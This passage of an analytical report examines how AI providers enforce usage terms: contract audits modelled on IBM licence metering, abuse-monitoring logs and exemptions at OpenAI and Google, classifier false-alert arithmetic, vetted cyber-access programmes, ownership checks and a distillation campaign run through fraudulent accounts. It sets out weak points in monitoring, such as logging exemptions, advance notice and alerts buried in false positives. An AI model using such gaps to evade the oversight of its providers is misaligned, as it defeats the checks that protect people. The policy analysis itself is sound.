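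A duty to report would still be useful, because the insurer can learn things about its users that the provider can't. But if the duty covers only breaches, it depends on the customer's opinion of its own conduct. Diageo thought its licence covered Connect, and an insurer that considers ten seconds per file a "meaningful" review will likewise sincerely believe it has nothing to report. A better clause would list reportable events, such as a refusal sent without a reviewer's name or a new group of people gaining access to the tool. The insurer could then report the facts without admitting a breach.

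Clause 6.2 treated an employee who exceeded his authority differently from a company that profited from overuse, and AI contracts could draw a similar distinction. Anthropic may suspend a customer over one user's conduct, so an insurer that reports a claims handler for trying to write malware gives Anthropic grounds to suspend the insurer. More customers would probably report such incidents if the contract promised not to suspend those that did so promptly and cut off the person responsible.

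The call centre points to a gap in rules about who may have access. A company that Anthropic's regional restrictions exclude could ask a permitted firm's staff to type in its requests and email back the answers. If the contract restricted only "access", the excluded company could argue that it never interacted with the model, just as Diageo's telephone customers never interacted with SAP's software. The provider would need a rule about whom the work is for, which would be hard to check because the requests would come from a legitimate account.

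### IBM's metering tool

IBM sells many of its programs by the processor core, so it faces the problem that divided Oracle and Mars. A program may run in a small virtual machine on a large server. By default, the customer must pay for "full capacity", meaning every active core in the physical server. Under what IBM calls sub-capacity licensing, customers can pay for only the cores available to the virtual machine if they keep a continuous record of those cores.

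IBM's *International Passport Advantage Agreement* (2024) requires customers to install the IBM License Metric Tool, or another tool that IBM approves, within 90 days of first deploying an eligible program, and to keep the tool up to date. They must run a report at least once a quarter, keep each report for at least two years and give IBM the reports on request. They must also name someone with the authority to resolve discrepancies, and they may not alter, omit or delete anything in the tool or its reports. Separately, every customer must prepare an annual report of all the IBM programs it has deployed and supply the data within 30 days of a request from IBM. These terms have applied to existing customers since November 2024, according to IBM's *Passport Advantage / Passport Advantage Express Revision 12 FAQs* (2024).

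The tool is free, but the customer provides the hardware and the labour. In a user guide, IBM (2022) describes a central server with a database, and a small program called an agent on every machine where the customer wants the lower price, including test machines. The agents find IBM's software and record how much processing power it can use. Someone then has to confirm which product each component belongs to, review the report and archive an "audit snapshot". Adding a virtual machine means installing and configuring another agent. IBM expects that most customers will need to review their reports monthly, and that some with fast-changing systems will need to do so weekly.

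The customer keeps all this telemetry until IBM asks for it. IBM wants to know the peak, the largest capacity available to the program at any time in the period. A single inspection can't establish that, because the customer might have shrunk the virtual machine the week before. IBM's *Virtualization Capacity (Sub-capacity) Licensing* names a few approved alternatives to its metering tool, such as Flexera One. Some customers used to count by hand under an exception, but IBM ended those exceptions in January 2024.

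### The price of a missing report

IBM rates each core at a number of units that depends on the processor. Suppose a customer runs a program in an 8-core virtual machine on a 64-core server, and IBM rates each core at 70 units.

| State of the customer's records | Calculation | Units to license |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 × 70 | 560 |
| Tool running, but without data about the server | 8 × 120 | 960 |
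| No valid reports | 64 × 70 | 4,480 |

The middle row shows the tool's default when the customer hasn't connected it to the software that manages its virtual machines. The tool then applies the highest rate, 120 units, though IBM acknowledges that the processors may need only 70 or 100. In the last row, the customer pays eight times as much as in the first for the same use of the same program.

Suppose the virtual machine grew to 9 cores during the quarter, so that the customer needs 70 more units. The customer could alter the report and buy nothing, but would need 3,920 more units if IBM found out and billed at full capacity. At the same price per unit, cheating saves money on average only if the chance of detection is below 70 in 3,920, or about 1.8 per cent. IBM can therefore make honesty cheaper by auditing only a small share of its customers, provided its auditors usually recognise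 an altered report.

Mars's contract with Oracle gave a customer much less reason to be honest, since Oracle would invoice only the difference. A customer that concealed overuse under such a clause would pay roughly what it already owed if it was caught, and nothing extra if it wasn't. The invoice alone would not deter it, though it might still fear a lawsuit or the loss of its licence.

IBM's rule penalizes carelessness as severely as fraud. A firm that used exactly what it paid for, but forgot to put the tool on a new server, may have to license that server at full capacity. This probably happens fairly often, since IBM writes in its guide that clients "often have difficulty" deploying the tools completely and accurately. A customer may offer its calls to IBM's support desk as proof that it tried, but IBM reserves the right to decide whether the customer took "prompt and reasonable steps".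 Because IBM also collects the fee, customers have some of the same grounds for suspicion as in an audit by Quest or Oracle.

Under IBM's agreement, a customer pays current prices for any overuse, plus up to two years of support, whether the overuse appears in its own annual report or an auditor discovers it. Customers therefore get no discount for reporting overuse themselves, though good records protect them from the much larger bill for full capacity. IBM could make voluntary reporting more attractive by charging less for overuse that the customer discloses first.

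The customer also chooses where to install the agents. If it deliberately leaves out a server, the total may be wrong even if the reports for its other machines are accurate. To catch this, IBM would have to look for its software on machines that supposedly have none, as KPMG did for TIBCO. IBM has kept the right to do so at every site where the customer uses its programs, so metering reduces the need for inspections but doesn't replace them.

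Lawyers for customers prefer weaker duties. ACC Docket offers a model clause that rules out audits and gives the vendor only a written compliance certificate, on request. The certificate may not "create a separate cause of action", so a false one would apparently give the vendor no additional claim. The article also advises companies to run their self-audits through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege can protect the results. Both suggestions make sense for the customer, but they would give a vendor very little reason to believe the certificate. However, the article also recommends being open with the vendor once the company has properly investigated a problem.

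### The outside auditors

Vendors often send an accounting firm to check the customer's count, as TIBCO did with KPMG. IBM's agreement provides for inspections by "IBM and its independent auditors". Customers often insist on an outside firm because some vendors' compliance staff have turned out to work for the sales department. But the outside firm also works for the vendor, and its independence depends a good deal on how the vendor pays it.

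According to ACC Docket, the vendor normally pays the auditor's fees unless the audit finds that the customer underpaid by more than an agreed share, such as five per cent. The customer then pays those fees as well as the shortfall. On a $10 million licence, that threshold is $500,000, and when the underpayment is close to it, a dispute over a few servers can decide who pays the auditor. Either way, the customer usually pays for its own staff, lawyers and consultants.

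A contingency fee is worse, because the auditor earns a share of whatever it finds. ACC Docket advises customers to exclude such fees in the contract. It also points out that the professional standards for independent accountants do not apply to software licence audits. An accounting firm doing a licence audit therefore does not owe the customer the neutrality it would owe when auditing a company's accounts, though customers may assume it does when they see a famous firm's name on the letter.

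A steady flow of work from one vendor can compromise an auditor even without a contingency fee. ACC Docket mentions a customer that argued in court that one of the four largest accounting firms was not "independent", as the contract required, because it had done so many audits for the vendor and had other ties to it. The case was still pending when the article appeared. The objection seems reasonable against any firm that hopes for more work from the vendor, though a firm with no experience of the vendor's licences would probably make more mistakes.

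Large accounting firms design systems for software customers and also check licences for vendors. Deloitte built Connect and Gen2 for Diageo and, in an unrelated dispute, helped Quest audit Nike. A firm that does both kinds of work could end up auditing a system it designed.

Customers may also overestimate how much the auditor keeps from the vendor. IBM promises to have a written confidentiality agreement with its auditor. That protects the customer's files from outsiders, but nothing in the clause stops the auditor from showing them to IBM, and the customer must give additional information to both on request. Another clause gives the customer some leverage. It bars each party from disclosing confidential information to the other's contractors without a separate signed agreement, and the customer can use that agreement to limit what the auditor passes on. The model clause in ACC Docket instead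 controls what the vendor may do with the findings. It requires both sides to keep everything they learn in the audit confidential, except where they need it to enforce their rights or the law compels disclosure.

An insurer would need stricter limits before it let an AI provider's auditor read its claims files. The auditor could keep the files to itself and tell the provider only whether a qualified person had reviewed the sampled refusals. If the insurer disputed the finding, the auditor could release the relevant files to the arbitrator with the patients' names removed. It is harder to decide who should pay for the audit. A five per cent threshold doesn't work for a purpose restriction, because a breach may not involve any unpaid fees. If the provider always pays, it will order few audits, and if the customer pays, the auditor has a reason to please the customer. If both sides chose and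 paid the auditor together, it would have less reason to favour either, though it might still hope that both would hire it again.

### Where a meter can help with purposes

IBM's tool doesn't record whether anyone used a program, let alone why. A company could use an IBM database to run its payroll or to keep files on its critics, and the quarterly reports would look the same. An AI provider already counts the requests its service receives, so having customers count them too would add little.

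Some rules about purpose do include something the customer can count. The insurer's claims system could record who reviewed each recommended refusal, how long the file was open and whether the reviewer changed the outcome. Such a record would be better evidence of a bad process than of a good one. If a quarterly report listed 2,000 refusals with a median review time of four seconds, the reviews would clearly not be meaningful. A median of 20 minutes would be more reassuring, but the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it.

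A security firm could similarly track permissions by tagging each session with the number of the client's signed authorisation letter and reporting how many sessions had no letter. An auditor could then pick some of the letters at random and ask the clients whether they had signed them. This would help the auditor check that the firm had the permission that makes its tests legal, but it would not reveal what the firm was trying to achieve.

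AI providers could also adopt IBM's way of treating missing records. A provider could grant the security firm special permission for penetration testing, on condition that it keeps these records, and withdraw the permission if a report is missing. The firm would then face the same restrictions as everyone else, and the provider wouldn't have to prove a breach. This should work for a firm that values the permission and isn't hiding anything worse than poor record-keeping.

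Self-measurement would not work for a firm that sells break-ins. IBM's penalty deters cheating because customers pay so much less if they report honestly. A criminal who reports his purpose truthfully loses his account immediately and may face prosecution, which is about as bad as being caught lying. However heavy the contractual penalty, lying remains his better choice as long as he has some chance of getting away with it.

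## Routine monitoring of API traffic at OpenAI and Google

When a provider hosts the model, customers' requests pass through its servers, so it can check how they use the model even if they lie in their quarterly reports. OpenAI and Google monitor this traffic for abuse all the time, without needing an audit clause or a visit to the customer. Both exempt some business customers from much of this monitoring, and at Google the exemption depends largely on which contract the customer has signed.

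### From an alert to a suspension

Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells access to models, describes how it handles suspected abuse of most of Google's own models. If classifiers find activity that needs investigating, Google may store the customer's prompts, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones and ask the customer to explain. Customers may lose access if they ignore the problem, or if their abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

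Asking the customer is the only one of these steps that brings in evidence from outside the traffic. A security firm, for example, could reply with its client's authorisation letter. It would have a strong reason to, because Google may suspend the firm's other Google Cloud services as well as its access to the model. A retailer that keeps its website and stock records on Google Cloud could lose those too, even if the alert was false.

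Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, if one of a customer's employees breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that employee's account, and may do so itself if the customer is slow. It may also suspend the customer's whole service for any violation of its policies. Before doing so, it must make reasonable efforts to give notice, except when it has to act without it. It must also make reasonable efforts to help restore access once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem. OpenAI's older Business Terms allowed suspension over policy violations only if they were "repeated or material", so the newer contract gives the company more discretion.

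The newer agreement also preserves evidence better than Anthropic's terms do. OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract's end, but it may keep abusive content if the law requires it or if it needs to protect someone from harm, so a customer under suspicion can't count on erasing the record by cancelling. The agreement also lets the customer request an audit report each year, but the report covers OpenAI's own security.

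### OpenAI's logs and exemptions

By default, OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Thirty days is usually enough time to follow up on an alert, but logs deleted by then can't be used to investigate concerns raised months later.

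OpenAI lists no abuse monitoring retention for speech transcription, so if a company transcribed secretly recorded phone calls, the transcripts would not appear in the abuse monitoring logs. If the company then asked a chat model to identify callers who had criticised the government, that request would normally stay in the logs for up to 30 days.

Business customers can apply for one of two exemptions, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, by contacting OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI must approve them, and they must accept additional requirements that its documentation on data controls does not specify. Both exemptions keep prompts and responses out of the abuse monitoring logs, but they differ in what OpenAI stores for other reasons. Some features need to save a conversation to continue it later. Modified Abuse Monitoring allows this, while ZDR switches off much of this storage. Under Modified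 Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI may therefore store a conversation for a month without it entering the logs that its investigators use. OpenAI might still be able to consult that copy, since the Services Agreement lets it use customer content to enforce its policies.

OpenAI may also keep the classifier results for these requests. The exemptions cover "customer content", but OpenAI describes classifier results as metadata derived from that content. If it keeps the results, an analyst could learn that an account had triggered a malware classifier 40 times in a week, though not what the requests contained.

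In return, exempted customers are "responsible for ensuring their users abide by" OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to use the API in line with its documentation, so this sentence probably binds them. It adds little to their formal obligations, since they are already responsible for their users, but it matters a great deal in practice because the customer may now be the only party able to read the text afterwards. OpenAI's additional requirements may include record-keeping rules like those IBM publishes for its customers, but outsiders cannot tell.

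The exemptions have limits. OpenAI scans images and files as customers upload them, and if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer has arranged. It can also withdraw an exemption for particular models and particular customers. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it may do so where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and may then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. A milder alternative puts the content in encrypted logs that no person may read unless the law requires it. (OpenAI also offers Private Safety Processing, in which software checks logs in storage that the customer controls.)

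Before it withdraws an exemption, OpenAI must notify the customer in writing. This is fair to an honest hospital, which can move its patient records elsewhere before anyone might read them. But the notice also alerts a dishonest customer, who can then follow the rules for a while. This is less of a problem when the suspect is a single employee or an outsider using a stolen key, because the notice goes to the company and the suspect may never see it.

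Where customers want their data stored also affects how OpenAI monitors them. A customer that wants OpenAI to keep its data in Canada, Japan or Britain must first have Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. For Europe, Safety Retention or the encrypted alternative also qualifies. An insurer in Frankfurt that would have accepted the ordinary 30-day logs must therefore give them up to keep its data in Europe. It also pays 10 per cent more for eligible models released since March 2026. Many of these customers probably care about data protection law and have no particular objection to abuse monitoring.

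### Google Cloud's three regimes

Google Cloud applies different rules to three groups of models: most of Google's own models, those it calls "Google Frontier Models", and other companies' models it designates as "Advanced AI". The rules also depend on the contract. Smaller customers typically accept Google's online terms, while large ones often sign a negotiated Cloud Master Agreement.

| | Most Google models | Google Frontier Models | Other companies' Advanced AI |
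|---|---|---|---|
| What Google may store | Prompts, once a classifier detects suspicious activity | Prompts and responses | All prompts and responses |
| Maximum period | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Place | The region the customer chose | The customer's own cloud environment | The region the customer chose |
| Human review | Flagged prompts | Flagged prompts, for customers on the online terms | Flagged prompts |
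| Effect of a master agreement | No prompt logging by default | Logging, but no human review by default | No general exemption; the model's maker may approve ZDR |

The only model in the Frontier category is Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), which, judging by its name, refuses fewer requests about computer security. Google may process these logs into "anonymized shingles". In computing, shingles are short, overlapping fragments of text that software can compare to find similar requests without anyone reading the whole conversation. This could reveal that five accounts were sending almost the same attack instructions, but it would be less useful against a single customer with an original plan.

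Advanced AI includes all versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Recent versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet fall under these rules only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's programme for verified security work. The rules therefore do not cover an insurer that summarises claims with Opus, but may cover a security firm that uses it to look for vulnerabilities. This seems sensible, since looking for vulnerabilities could do far more damage in the wrong hands.

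Both Google and the model's maker run automated tools on the Advanced AI logs, and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Anthropic insists on receiving the data. Before a customer uses any Advanced AI model in a project, someone with authority to bind the customer must accept a safety addendum. An administrator can deny everyone else the permission needed to accept it, so that a developer without that authority cannot agree to let Google log the customer's confidential prompts.

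None of the three regimes lets customers protect the abuse logs with their own encryption keys. Google Cloud offers customer-managed keys, which prevent anyone from reading a customer's stored data without its permission, but they don't apply to these logs, even when Google stores them inside the customer's own environment. This is probably because a customer suspected of abuse could withdraw its key and make the evidence unreadable. But a bank that pays for its own keys to control who reads its data may be surprised to find a copy that those keys don't protect. OpenAI also lets customers use their own keys for the data it stores to run its features.

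### Large customers and light inspection

Under Google's ordinary rules, a start-up that pays by credit card may have its suspicious prompts stored for 90 days and read by a Google employee. A multinational with a master agreement is exempt from this unless it has agreed otherwise. Classifiers may still run on its traffic, since the stated exemption is from logging, but Google would have no stored prompts to investigate.

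There are decent reasons for this. Google knows who the multinational is and where to find it. The multinational has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to lose, whereas a criminal would rather open an account under a false name and abandon it a week later. Large customers also send more of other people's confidential information. A Google employee searching a bank's prompts for a fraudster may read the account details of a thousand innocent people. The bank could also switch to a provider that asks for less.

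These reasons show only that the company itself is unlikely to be planning a crime. They are much weaker evidence about its 80,000 employees or someone who has stolen one of its keys, and a larger company has more employees and more keys. Large organisations are also best placed to carry out some of the prohibited uses. A telephone company or a police force might put a city under surveillance, which a lone hacker can't do, and either could be big enough to negotiate its contract.

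How much verification a logging exemption removes depends on the rule. Google loses little by not reading the insurer's prompts, because they can't show how an adjuster reviewed a claim. But a request to list everyone who visited a mosque twice in a month is itself strong evidence of surveillance, and an exemption removes that evidence when it would have been easy to collect.

Google's newer rules rely less on the type of contract. A master agreement still exempts customers from human review for the one Frontier model, but not from logging. For Advanced AI it gives no automatic exemption, and customers need approval for ZDR from the company that made the model. Basing exemptions on the model and its use seems better than basing them on the contract, because the size of a customer's bill is a poor guide to what its staff might do. Google could also limit lighter monitoring to customers that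 keep good records, as IBM does with its lower price.

### Ten bad sessions in a million

Even a provider entitled to read all its API traffic can review only a small part of it, so it relies on a classifier to choose which sessions its reviewers see. Suppose ten sessions in a million involve serious misuse, such as breaking into a hospital's network, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless sessions. It would produce nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 0.9 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

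Most alerts would be false even if the classifier erred on only one harmless session in a thousand, because there are 99,999 harmless sessions for every bad one. A reviewer who opened the alerts in random order would typically read more than a hundred for each real case, and might well start dismissing them without looking closely.

Providers can add a second check, for example a slower and more expensive model that reads the entire session. If it keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and removes 99 per cent of the false ones, the result looks like this on average:

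| | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct | Bad sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| After the second check | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.9 |

At ten minutes an alert, a reviewer would need about 168 hours to get through the first list and three hours for the second. With the second list, however, the provider misses nearly two bad sessions instead of one. The second list is usually still the better choice, though perhaps not if the missed session concerns a biological weapon.

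The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false alerts come from security firms testing systems with the owner's permission. A second model reading the same text may be unable to tell these firms from criminals. If it removes 99 per cent of the other 800, about 208 false alerts remain, and fewer than 4 per cent of the remaining alerts are correct. The firms' authorisation letters would help much more here than additional computing power.

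Counting alerts by account can help a provider detect misuse by small customers. If the classifier's mistakes fell at random, fewer than one in 6,000 harmless accounts with 100 sessions each would collect three or more alerts, so a small account with nine would deserve a close look. In practice, mistakes cluster, because a firm whose ordinary work looks suspicious will trigger the classifier repeatedly. An honest enterprise with a million sessions would also produce about 1,000 false alerts, and nine more would not stand out. Large customers are therefore harder to monitor, even when the provider has the right to inspect their traffic.

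The same classifier would work very well against common misuse. If 10,000 of the million sessions were spam, it would catch 9,000 and wrongly flag 990, so about 90 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A provider could reasonably act on such alerts with little human help, but it most needs someone to read the text when the misuse is rare and serious.

Under ZDR, a human reviewer would see at most a score for each of the 18 remaining alerts. More than half of these alerts would be wrong even after the second check, so they would be a poor basis for cutting off a hospital or a bank. OpenAI could ask the customer what happened, or impose Safety Retention and wait for another attempt. Either might work against a careless employee who keeps trying, but someone who needed only one answer would already have it.

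### What the companies publish about enforcement

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a newer edition of the Stanford index that Klyman cited, shows that disclosure still varies a good deal. It scored 13 companies on five questions about acceptable use. Anthropic satisfied all five, Google four and OpenAI three. All the companies disclosed who may use their models and for what, so OpenAI satisfied only one of the other three questions, which covered the enforcement process, enforcement statistics and regional differences.

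OpenAI disclosed more for the 2024 edition of the index, when it described a mix of reviewers and classifiers, a progression from warnings to temporary suspensions and bans, and investigations of unusual API traffic. In 2025, Wan and colleagues contrasted this with the documentation for its o3 model, which contained little more than a statement that o3 could refuse to use its image tool if a prompt might break the rules. OpenAI supplied its own answers for the index, so the researchers probably didn't overlook a better description. But the index measures what companies publish, so a lower score does not mean that OpenAI monitored less. Its contract and data documentation still describe many of the steps it takes.

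The 2025 edition also replaced its questions about whether companies justify their decisions and allow appeals. A company can now get full marks on acceptable use without explaining how a customer can challenge a ban. This is a pity, because monitoring is bound to flag some honest customers by mistake. Under OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies, users can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake, but the policies include no figures on how often appeals succeed.

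Anthropic does publish the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and gave the same counts for the next two half-years.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
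| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic thus reversed about one ban in 800 over these 18 months. That isn't its error rate, because the owners of about 96 per cent of the banned accounts never appealed. Some were surely guilty, but others may have been innocent and found it easier to open a new account or switch to another company's model. Few appeals succeeded, which may mean that Anthropic makes few mistakes or that it is reluctant to admit them, since it judges the appeals itself.

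The counts are even less informative about business customers, because Anthropic does not separate API accounts from consumer accounts. Most of the banned accounts are probably consumer ones, since there are far more of them. A ban on a company with 10,000 users counts the same as a ban on one person. Anthropic also publishes a transparency report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but it covers only certain features of Claude.ai, its chat service.

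Comparing ban counts over time is risky too. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its enforcement actions, including bans, as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions. Part of the increase from 690,000 to 1.45 million bans could therefore come from a broader definition of violations, or from a campaign against accounts in excluded countries, rather than from a change in what people asked Claude to do.

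Anthropic's child safety figures show how much a change in detection might affect a count. The company reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. In August, its description of its detection methods mentioned only matching uploads against known images. By January, the description also included classifiers, which can recognise images that nobody has catalogued. Abuse seems unlikely to have grown eightfold in six months, so better detection probably explains much of the increase.

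Case reports give a better idea of what monitoring can find, although companies choose which cases to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Anthropic published reports in March and August 2025 on real attempts to misuse Claude, describing how it detected them and what it did in response. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also mentions an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats. This could help one provider recognise an attack that another has already seen.

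For business customers, the most useful unpublished figure would be the share of traffic that is exempt from logging or human review. If it were 2 per cent, the exemptions would make little difference to enforcing most of the terms. If it were 60 per cent, a fall in bans among enterprise customers might mean only that the provider had stopped monitoring them. Publishing the figure would reveal nothing about any individual customer, and a provider could calculate it from its billing records.

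## Checking who the customer is: vetted access and resold accounts

A paid security tester and a criminal can send the same prompts, so Anthropic and OpenAI ask people who do security work to identify themselves before giving them models that refuse fewer security requests. Because applicants want this access, the provider can ask them for documents that it would struggle to get from a customer already under suspicion.

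### What applicants must show

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026. Customers don't need it to review code or fix known flaws, but they may need it if Anthropic's safeguards keep blocking their permitted work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
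| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every applicant has to pass an identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals must show a physical passport, driving licence or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. The images stay with Persona, an outside verification company, but Anthropic can view them there, for example to review an appeal.

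For Red Team Access, a firm must also show that it tests security professionally. An established testing company needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller company without one needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. A company's in-house red team, employees who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up at the source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

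OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with the lower tier, Blue, for defensive work inside the company. The higher tier, Red, needs separate approval. According to OpenAI, a company's administrator must submit the application and state how the company will use the models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, the kind banks use to identify new customers. Since October 2026, individuals have also needed a physical security key to keep their access.

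Approved customers get fewer refusals, but both companies' usage policies still apply to them. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less for customers with Blue, while the Astra model keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A criminal who passes them would be more dangerous than if the programme didn't exist, because OpenAI would have relaxed its other safeguards for him. The case for running it anyway is that honest defenders need the same abilities and probably make up most of the applicants.

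### Facts and declarations

An application mixes facts that somebody else can confirm with statements that depend on the applicant's honesty.

| Claim | Support for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a real person | Photo ID and possibly a selfie | The person may be acting for someone else |
| The company exists | A registration number that the provider can look up | The register doesn't show who will use the model |
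| The firm tests security professionally | An accreditation on a public list | One of its employees may have other plans |
| Its staff have passed background checks | The firm's attestation | The checks may have been superficial |
| Each test has the system owner's permission | The firm's confirmation | The permission may be missing or cover a different system |
| The work is defensive | A description written by the firm | The description may be false, or may stop being true |

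An applicant's most important statements are the hardest to confirm in advance. A testing firm can't attach permission letters for next year's tests because it hasn't arranged those tests yet. Anthropic accepts a redacted statement of work from a small testing firm, but this proves only that the firm once had a real client.

Verified facts about a customer give indirect evidence of its purpose, because an accredited firm with several years of clients has a lot to lose. These facts are weaker evidence about individual employees, as with Google's large customers. In IT Brew (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan makes a similar point about OpenAI's earlier ID check, which verified the organisation but not its individual users. In its general check of API customers, OpenAI can compare a company's details with official registration or tax records, but to assess the intended use it has to start from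 what the company tells it.

Under OpenAI's August 2026 terms for Trusted Access, the customer warrants that its answers are "true and correct in all respects", and OpenAI treats false or misleading information as a material breach. The person who signs declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after proper inquiry, but an honest mistake could still put the customer in breach. The customer must also compensate OpenAI, without the usual limits on liability, for what OpenAI has to pay third parties because of forbidden use. A bank's security department would take this clause seriously, but a front company with no assets would have little reason to do so.

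### What happens after approval

Anthropic's software enforces some of the conditions. If a company gives more than 75 users Red Team Access, every workspace loses that access until the company is back within the limit. A workspace also stays inactive until the company switches off API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model. No software setting can confirm that the 75 users passed their background checks.

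Anthropic normally keeps participants' data so that it can monitor for misuse, but customers that already have a data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models may use the programme internally with zero data retention (ZDR). The initial check matters more for these customers because Anthropic has less data to examine afterwards. It can limit or withdraw any participant's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

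OpenAI relies partly on customers to report problems it can't see. They must tell it about material changes to their answers, and must report at once if they reasonably suspect that someone is using the access for an unapproved purpose. However, OpenAI may respond by suspending the customer without a refund, and the terms promise no leniency to a customer that comes forward.

Both companies also limit who can benefit from an approval. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing or selling access without its written consent. Anthropic's approval covers a firm's own systems by default, and a firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate approval for each service. The clients never prompt the model and receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. This is sensible, because Anthropic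 would have vetted the seller but none of the buyers.

An earlier October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusing an organisation. One was the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over its access. The list also included greater caution towards firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, so a firm could pass every identity check and still be refused because of its customers. The current version omits the list, which leaves applicants with less idea why Anthropic might turn them down.

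### Owners behind the customer

Anthropic bars companies in which owners in unsupported regions hold, directly or indirectly, a stake of more than 50 per cent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). To enforce this rule, Anthropic has to check who owns the company that signs the contract.

Even with complete records, a provider has to decide what counts as owning a company "indirectly". Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company only 36 per cent of the German firm, but it controls the holding company, which controls the German firm. Anthropic says the rule targets ownership structures that subject a company to "control" from places such as China, so the rule would probably bar the German firm. An owner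 with 45 per cent and the right to appoint the board would be harder to find, since a shareholder register may not mention that right.

The rule also costs Anthropic sales. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites an Anthropic executive who discussed the effect on revenue with the Financial Times and said the aim was to curb military and intelligence use by Beijing. Much of the burden falls on honest companies, because they disclose their owners, while a barred company willing to lie can buy through someone with no visible connection to it.

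### Twenty-four thousand fraudulent accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers often do it with their own models. Anthropic said the laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

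| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Evidence specific to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
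| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for similar prompts, payments and timing across many accounts. It also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which would be unremarkable for a small software firm, so a reviewer who examined one account at a time could easily have passed them all.

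Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good evidence that accounts belong together, but they don't identify who runs them. Metadata that leads to a named researcher comes much closer. Researchers might use Claude without telling their employer, though they would be unlikely to run hundreds of coordinated accounts that way. Anthropic also observed that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but this is weaker evidence because plenty of ordinary customers are just as eager to try a new model.

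Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions but didn't publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check them. It also competes with all three laboratories and used the report to argue for restrictions on chip exports. None of the three had replied publicly or answered requests for comment when TechInformed published its article on the accusations.

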